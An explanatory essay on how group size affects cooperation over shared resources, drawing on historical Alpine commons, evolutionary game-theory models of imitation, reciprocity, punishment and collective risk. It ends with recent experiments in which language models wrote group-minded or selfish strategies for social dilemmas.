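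Suppose there were once 100 small communities and 100 large ones, and 70 of the small ones but only 40 of the large ones looked after their forests. If half of the failed large communities broke up before a researcher arrived, and all the small ones were still there, the researcher would find a success rate of 70 per cent for small communities and 57 per cent, rather than 40, for large ones. If three-quarters of the failed large communities had broken up, the large ones would look slightly more successful than the small ones, at 73 per cent.

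Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* describes research on hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that managed forests and pastures collectively between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries. The region's population more than doubled in that time, but the average community stayed the same size because those that grew too large split into two or more independent ones. Communities that shared forests were about as large as those that shared pastures, which suggests that the limit came from people's ability to run a community together and not from the resource. Wade reached a similar conclusion about water.

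Splitting a community makes sense in the plain model, as long as each new community can keep the other off its share. Sixteen selfish users of one pool keep 22 per cent of the rent. If they divide the pool in half and eight use each part, they keep 39.5 per cent. But once communities adjust their size, a survey taken at one moment can hardly measure the effect of size, because the large communities that remain either cope unusually well or have not split yet.

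Definitions of size cause a similar problem. Yang and colleagues note that Olson counted everyone who could belong to a group, while most researchers count those who take part. If a council keeps outsiders away from its forest, and so has only 60 members in a village of 300 households, it is small because its rules work. Poteete and Ostrom suggest more generally that a group's size may be as much a sign of successful institutions as a cause of them.

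The disappearance of failed communities from the data does not easily explain a curve that peaks in the middle. It should make the smallest and largest communities look better than they otherwise would, which flattens a peak. A false peak is more likely to come from villages changing size. If people leave villages that have ruined their woods, the failures end up small. If thriving villages grow and then divide, the successes end up medium-sized, and the largest villages are those that can't agree on how to divide.

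None of this could have happened in Wolong, where officials fixed the groups and households could not switch. The peak there is therefore the best field evidence that medium-sized groups do better because of their size. But Wolong's groups had at most 16 households, so even the largest would have been too small to pay for the guard in the rupee example.

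## Can restraint spread by imitation in a large group?

The users in the earlier models calculate which harvest earns them the most. A fisher can instead notice which boat owner has just bought a new engine and copy how that owner fishes. Evolutionary game theory models populations in which people imitate rather than calculate, and strategies that earn more gain followers. In these models, the effect of group size depends heavily on whom people copy.

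### Copying the best earner in the same pool

Ines and Tor each fish four days and earn 16 crates, which is the equilibrium for two users who each calculate their best response. Ines then tries a fifth day. Each day now brings in 3 crates after costs, so she earns 15 and Tor earns 12. She has lost one crate and Tor has lost four, so she now earns more than he does. If Tor copies the higher earner, he will also fish five days. The same thing happens with a sixth day, and at six days each, both earn nothing.

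The process stops there. If Ines tries a seventh day, she loses 7 crates and Tor loses 6. If she drops back to five days, she earns 5 crates and Tor earns 6. Tor doesn't want to copy her in either case.

In the quadratic pool, a user's rent is their own harvest multiplied by a − w − bX, which is the same for everybody. As long as any rent remains, the largest harvester earns the most, so users who copy the highest earner copy the largest harvest until the rent is gone. Eight imitators in the running example end up at nine tokens each, or 72 in total, the same total that an unlimited number of calculating users would reach. Calculating users keep more of the rent in smaller groups, but imitators keep none of it in a group of any size.

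Economists first worked this out for competing firms. Mark Schaffer showed in the late 1980s that the firms that survive economic selection need not be those that maximise profits, because a firm can also get ahead by hurting its rivals more than itself. Fernando Vega-Redondo (1997) studied firms that copy whichever quantity earned the most in the previous period and occasionally make mistakes. In the long run they behave as if each took the market price as given, much as Gordon's fishers look only at the average catch. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to a wider class of games that includes common-pool resources, and *Evolutionary Stability in Common Pool Resources* (Atzenhoffer, 2008) applied the evolutionary approach directly to the commons.

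Laboratory market experiments provide some support for this. Players who know only what they need to choose their best reply tend to settle at the equilibrium, but those who can also see what their rivals chose and earned compete much harder. By this logic, a fishing village that publishes each boat's catch and profits might make overfishing worse, even though the same information would help it catch cheats.

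The theory is fragile because it requires all users to have identical costs. Suppose that one of the eight users at nine tokens has a cost of 4.95 per token instead of 5. If she drops to eight tokens, she earns 2.40 and the others earn 2.25, so they copy her. They would also copy her if she went back up, so restraint does not prevail, but a cost difference of 1 per cent is enough to keep the rent from settling at zero.

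### Copying people who use other pools

Ines's fifth day made her look successful only because it had hurt the one person she could be compared with. If Tor also watched boats in other bays, he would see that they earned 16 crates to Ines's 15, and he would have no reason to copy her.

To see how much this matters, suppose there are several identical pools. Chance divides P users among them afresh each season, N to a pool, and users copy successful people anywhere in the population. A harvest is stable if nobody who tries a different one earns more than the others do on average. With the running example's numbers, that harvest is

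72/(N + (P − N)/(P − 1)).

With a single pool, P equals N and each user takes 72/N, which eliminates the rent. As the number of pools grows, each user's harvest approaches 72/(N + 1), the equilibrium for users who calculate their most profitable harvest.

| Number of pools | Efficiency with two users per pool | Efficiency with eight users per pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 23.4% |
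| 10 | 87.2% | 36.7% |
| No limit | 88.9% | 39.5% |

A larger population therefore helps if the number of people per pool stays the same. Small groups regain their advantage once there are a few other pools to compare with. But imitation of this kind never does better than selfish calculation. To do better, people need strategies that respond to what others do.

### Reciprocators in large groups

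Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked in 1988 whether reciprocity could spread in groups as it can in pairs. In their model, groups drawn from a large population play a repeated N-person Prisoner's Dilemma. Defectors never cooperate. Reciprocators cooperate in the first round and then continue only if enough of the others cooperated in the previous round.

The difficulty is easy to see with numbers. Suppose that holding back costs a user 1 each season and brings the group 1.5, which all N members share equally, and that after each season there is a nine in ten chance of another. The reciprocators insist on everybody's cooperation. A group made up entirely of reciprocators then earns 0.5 per head for nine further seasons on average, or 4.5 in all, while a single defector ends cooperation after the first season. If a share p of the population are reciprocators, they earn more than defectors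 when

4.5 · p^(N − 1) > 1 − 1.5/N.

In pairs, reciprocity spreads once 6 per cent of the population practise it. The share has to be 52 per cent in groups of four, 78 per cent in groups of eight and 92 per cent in groups of twenty. If the share is too low, reciprocity dies out. The calculation is similar to the earlier one of how much confidence users need in one another, except that worried users can be persuaded to trust the others.

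More tolerant reciprocators would not solve the problem. In a group of eight, cooperators gain only if there are at least six of them, because with five each would give up 1 and get back 0.94. Reciprocators can therefore tolerate at most two defectors, and those two do better than everyone else in the group. Even with that tolerance, if half the population are reciprocators, a given reciprocator finds enough others for cooperation to be worthwhile in 23 per cent of groups of eight, 8 per cent of groups of twenty and fewer than one in a thousand groups of a hundred.

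Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise the result by saying that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten people unless the members are very closely related. Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, considers this conclusion premature because it assumes that reciprocators either cooperate fully or stop. The results change significantly if people instead adjust their contributions gradually to the others' average contribution.

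Under the strict rule, one defector ends cooperation at once in a group of any size. If everyone else instead gives the average of what the others gave last time, their contributions fall by a seventh each season in a group of eight but by only 1 per cent in a group of a hundred. Success then depends on the share of defectors, not on whether there are any, which is a much easier test for a large group to pass. But the defector can also benefit from the others' contributions for longer.

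### When a group can lose everything

Some commons collapse if too few people hold back. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, modeled groups of N people who each start with the same sum. A cooperator gives up a fraction c of it, and a defector gives nothing. If fewer than M members cooperate, there is a probability r that everyone loses whatever they have left. People then copy others who did better.

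A contribution changes the outcome only when exactly M − 1 of the other members contribute. If a share x of the population cooperates, the chance of this is

C(N − 1, M − 1) · x^(M − 1) · (1 − x)^(N − M),

where C(N − 1, M − 1) is the number of ways to pick M − 1 people from N − 1. Cooperation spreads when this chance, multiplied by r, is greater than c. That can happen only in a middle range. If almost nobody cooperates, one more contribution won't save the group, and if nearly everyone does, the group is safe without it. So below some share of cooperators, cooperation dies out, and above it, the population settles at a higher share at which cooperators and defectors live side by side.

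The table shows this for a large population in which contributing costs a tenth of the starting sum, half the group must contribute, and loss is certain if too few do.

| Group size | Highest chance that one person's contribution decides the outcome | Cooperation dies out below | Cooperation otherwise settles at | Groups that then succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 4% | 80% | 97% |
| 8 | 29% | 19% | 70% | 94% |
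| 24 | 16% | 38% | 58% | 85% |
| 48 | 12% | 45% | 53% | 71% |

In larger groups, cooperation is harder to start and settles at a lower level. If contributing cost 15 per cent instead of 10, cooperation could not last in groups of 48, because no member's chance of deciding the outcome would ever reach 15 per cent. In simulations with 50 people and groups of 4 to 48, Santos and Pacheco also found that cooperation was most common in small groups.

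They found the same trend when groups of every size needed only two cooperators, but the trend matters less in that case. By the formula, the share of cooperators falls from 80 per cent in groups of four to about 7 per cent in groups of 48. Yet groups of 48 still succeed 88 per cent of the time, because 7 per cent of 48 people is on average more than three, and only two are needed.

Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated a related game in which players could contribute over several rounds. Smaller groups began to contribute at a lower risk of disaster than larger groups did.

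Santos and Pacheco conclude that many local agreements on climate change may work better than world summits. Their model supports this only if a small group that meets its own target escapes the loss. That is true of villages that each maintain their own dike, but not of the climate or a fish stock that many villages share, because a village that holds back can still lose everything if the others do not.

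### Users who punish overharvesters

In a single pool, the largest harvester earns the most, so restraint can't spread by imitation unless something, such as punishment, changes that. Maine lobster fishers, for example, warn people who set traps in another group's territory and illegally destroy their gear if they continue. Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, asked whether this kind of punishment could survive when people gradually switch to whatever earns more.

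In one model, n users share a pool. Defectors take a large harvest and cooperators a small one. Enforcers also take the small harvest, but give up some of their earnings to punish every defector. More users adopt a strategy when it earns more than the average.

A population of defectors is always stable, because a lone enforcer lowers its own payoff by punishing them all and achieves nothing. A population of cooperators and enforcers can also be stable, as long as the enforcers' combined punishment takes more from a defector than the extra harvest is worth. With no defectors to punish, enforcers lose nothing. If a few defectors appear, they do badly and disappear before the losses from punishing them make enforcers much rarer.

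Larger groups do not necessarily need many more enforcers. Suppose the running example's pool grows with the group, so that the optimum stays at 4.5 tokens per user. Defectors harvest the equilibrium amount, and each enforcer's punishment lowers a defector's payoff by 7. By Sethi and Somanathan's condition, the extra harvest is worth 31.5 in a group of eight, 36.6 in a group of twenty and 39.7 in a group of a hundred. Five enforcers are enough for the group of eight, and six for either larger group. This agrees with one reading of Carpenter's punishment experiment, that free riders give way to a few critics whatever the group size.

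Larger groups have more trouble establishing the norm of restraint. If a tenth of the population defects, each enforcer in a group of a hundred has to punish ten people, while an enforcer in a typical group of eight has to punish one at most. Sethi and Somanathan expect punishment to weaken as a community grows, because people care less about the disapproval of strangers. Population growth can also raise the price of the resource and lower wages, which both make overharvesting more attractive. Sethi and Somanathan conclude that population growth will probably make the norm less stable.

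The effect of newcomers also depends on the village's rule. If the village keeps its total harvest the same, each person's share shrinks and the gain from breaking the rule rises. If it keeps each person's share the same, the gain from breaking the rule is smaller, but the larger total harvest leaves less in the pool.

A norm can also end suddenly. When there are no defectors, cooperators earn as much as enforcers, so the number of enforcers can drift down. Nobody would notice the decline until a rise in the price of fish brought in defectors whom the remaining enforcers could not deter. If the price fell again, restraint would not return, because a population of defectors is also stable. This could help explain why communities that have looked after a resource for generations sometimes ruin it within a few years.

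### Why larger groups do better on a grid

In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2011) got the opposite result to most of these models. They placed players on a large square grid to play a public goods game in groups, each made up of one player and that player's neighbours. Group size ranged from 5 to 445. Every player was the centre of one group, so each belonged to as many groups as a group had members. Players then sometimes copied someone who had earned more.

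In a population that mixes freely, cooperators survive only if each member's return on a contributed token is at least 1, whatever the size of the group. On the grid, cooperators survived with much lower returns, and the return they needed was lower in larger groups.

The advantage was greatest when players copied only their four nearest neighbours but collected earnings from much larger groups. It was smaller when they copied anyone in the groups they belonged to. A player surrounded by cooperators earns from many distant players but competes for imitators only with its neighbours. Cooperators can therefore form clusters whose members earn more than defectors surrounded by other defectors. In groups of 301, these clusters at first spread until few defectors remained. Those few then earned so much from the others' contributions that, when the return was too low, defection spread again until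 no cooperators were left.

This does not carry over to a shared pool, for two reasons. First, clusters need separate neighbourhoods that earn different amounts. If everyone fishes the same stock, a cluster of careful fishers earns no more per day at sea than anyone else, and less in total.

The other reason is that Szolnoki and Perc compared groups by each member's return, so a token contributed to a larger group was worth far more in total. In groups of five, cooperation died out when each contributed token returned 0.74 to each member, or 3.7 to the whole group. In groups of 301, it died out at 0.24 each, or 72 in total. A group of five never needs a total return above 5, since each contributor then gets the whole token back. If the total return stays the same as people join, as it does for a given total harvest from a shared pool, larger groups on the grid need a far higher one than smaller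 groups do to sustain cooperation. Szolnoki and Perc's result therefore applies to goods that sharing does not use up, like the breakwater.

### Strategies that language models write

Computer programs that act for people may also share a resource. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of many AI assistants using one online service, which slows down for all of them if too many use it heavily. They asked three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy in the interest of the group and half for a selfish one. Each model described its strategy in words and then turned it into a short program, and the programs played the games.

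One game was a linear public goods game in which a contribution returned 2 to the group whatever the group's size. Another required half the group to contribute. In the third, players harvested from a stock that regrew between rounds and was larger for larger groups. Players who held back took half of an equal share of the stock, and the others took a full share. The stock recovered completely if everyone held back and was gone after the first of the 20 rounds if nobody did.

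Under the rules of this harvesting game, one greedy player lowers the next round's stock by 16 per cent in a group of four and by 0.8 per cent in a group of 64. The greedy player doubles their catch in either case. The same thing happens in Hardin's pasture.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each relied on one model and one type of prompt. In each generation, the users played four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared results with one other user, and was more likely to switch to that user's model and prompt if the other user had earned more. The table shows the average over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

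| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods: users with group-minded prompts** | 40% | 11% |
| **Public goods: welfare** | 65% | 4% |
| **Half must contribute: users with group-minded prompts** | 18% | 9% |
| **Half must contribute: welfare** | 57% | 23% |
| **Shared stock: users with group-minded prompts** | 56% | 19% |
| **Shared stock: welfare** | 91% | 15% |

*Welfare runs from 0 for the worst possible total to 100 per cent for the best.*

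Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in groups of four to competition between groups. If half the users have group-minded prompts, one in sixteen groups of four consists entirely of such users. Those groups do well, and other users copy their members. With 64 to a group, the chance that a group is entirely group-minded is less than one in a billion billion, so nearly every group is a similar mixture, in which the selfish users do better.

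Imitation explains only part of the drop. Even when all 64 players used Gemini's group-minded strategies, they reached only 50 per cent of the possible welfare from the shared stock. Strategies labelled selfish can also show restraint. In groups of four, 41 per cent of users ended up with Gemini's selfish strategies, and the stock still did well because those strategies were unusually willing to hold back at the start. The players could not talk, punish or tell one another apart, and they could choose between only two harvest levels.

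The number of users was 512 in both conditions, so the experiment shows the effect of a larger group, not a larger population. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead kept groups at six players and varied the number of agents who copied one another. Five language models played a game in which six players had 40 units each and together needed to put 120 into a common fund over ten rounds, or they might lose what they had left. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs to calculate which model imitation would favour.

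The member who contributes least to a group always earns the most, just as the largest harvester does in a pool. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation therefore favoured the model that gave the least, Qwen3-235B. With a 90 per cent risk of loss, groups chosen by imitation met the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. This switch occurred with a population of only seven or eight, but not when agents gave little weight to differences in earnings.
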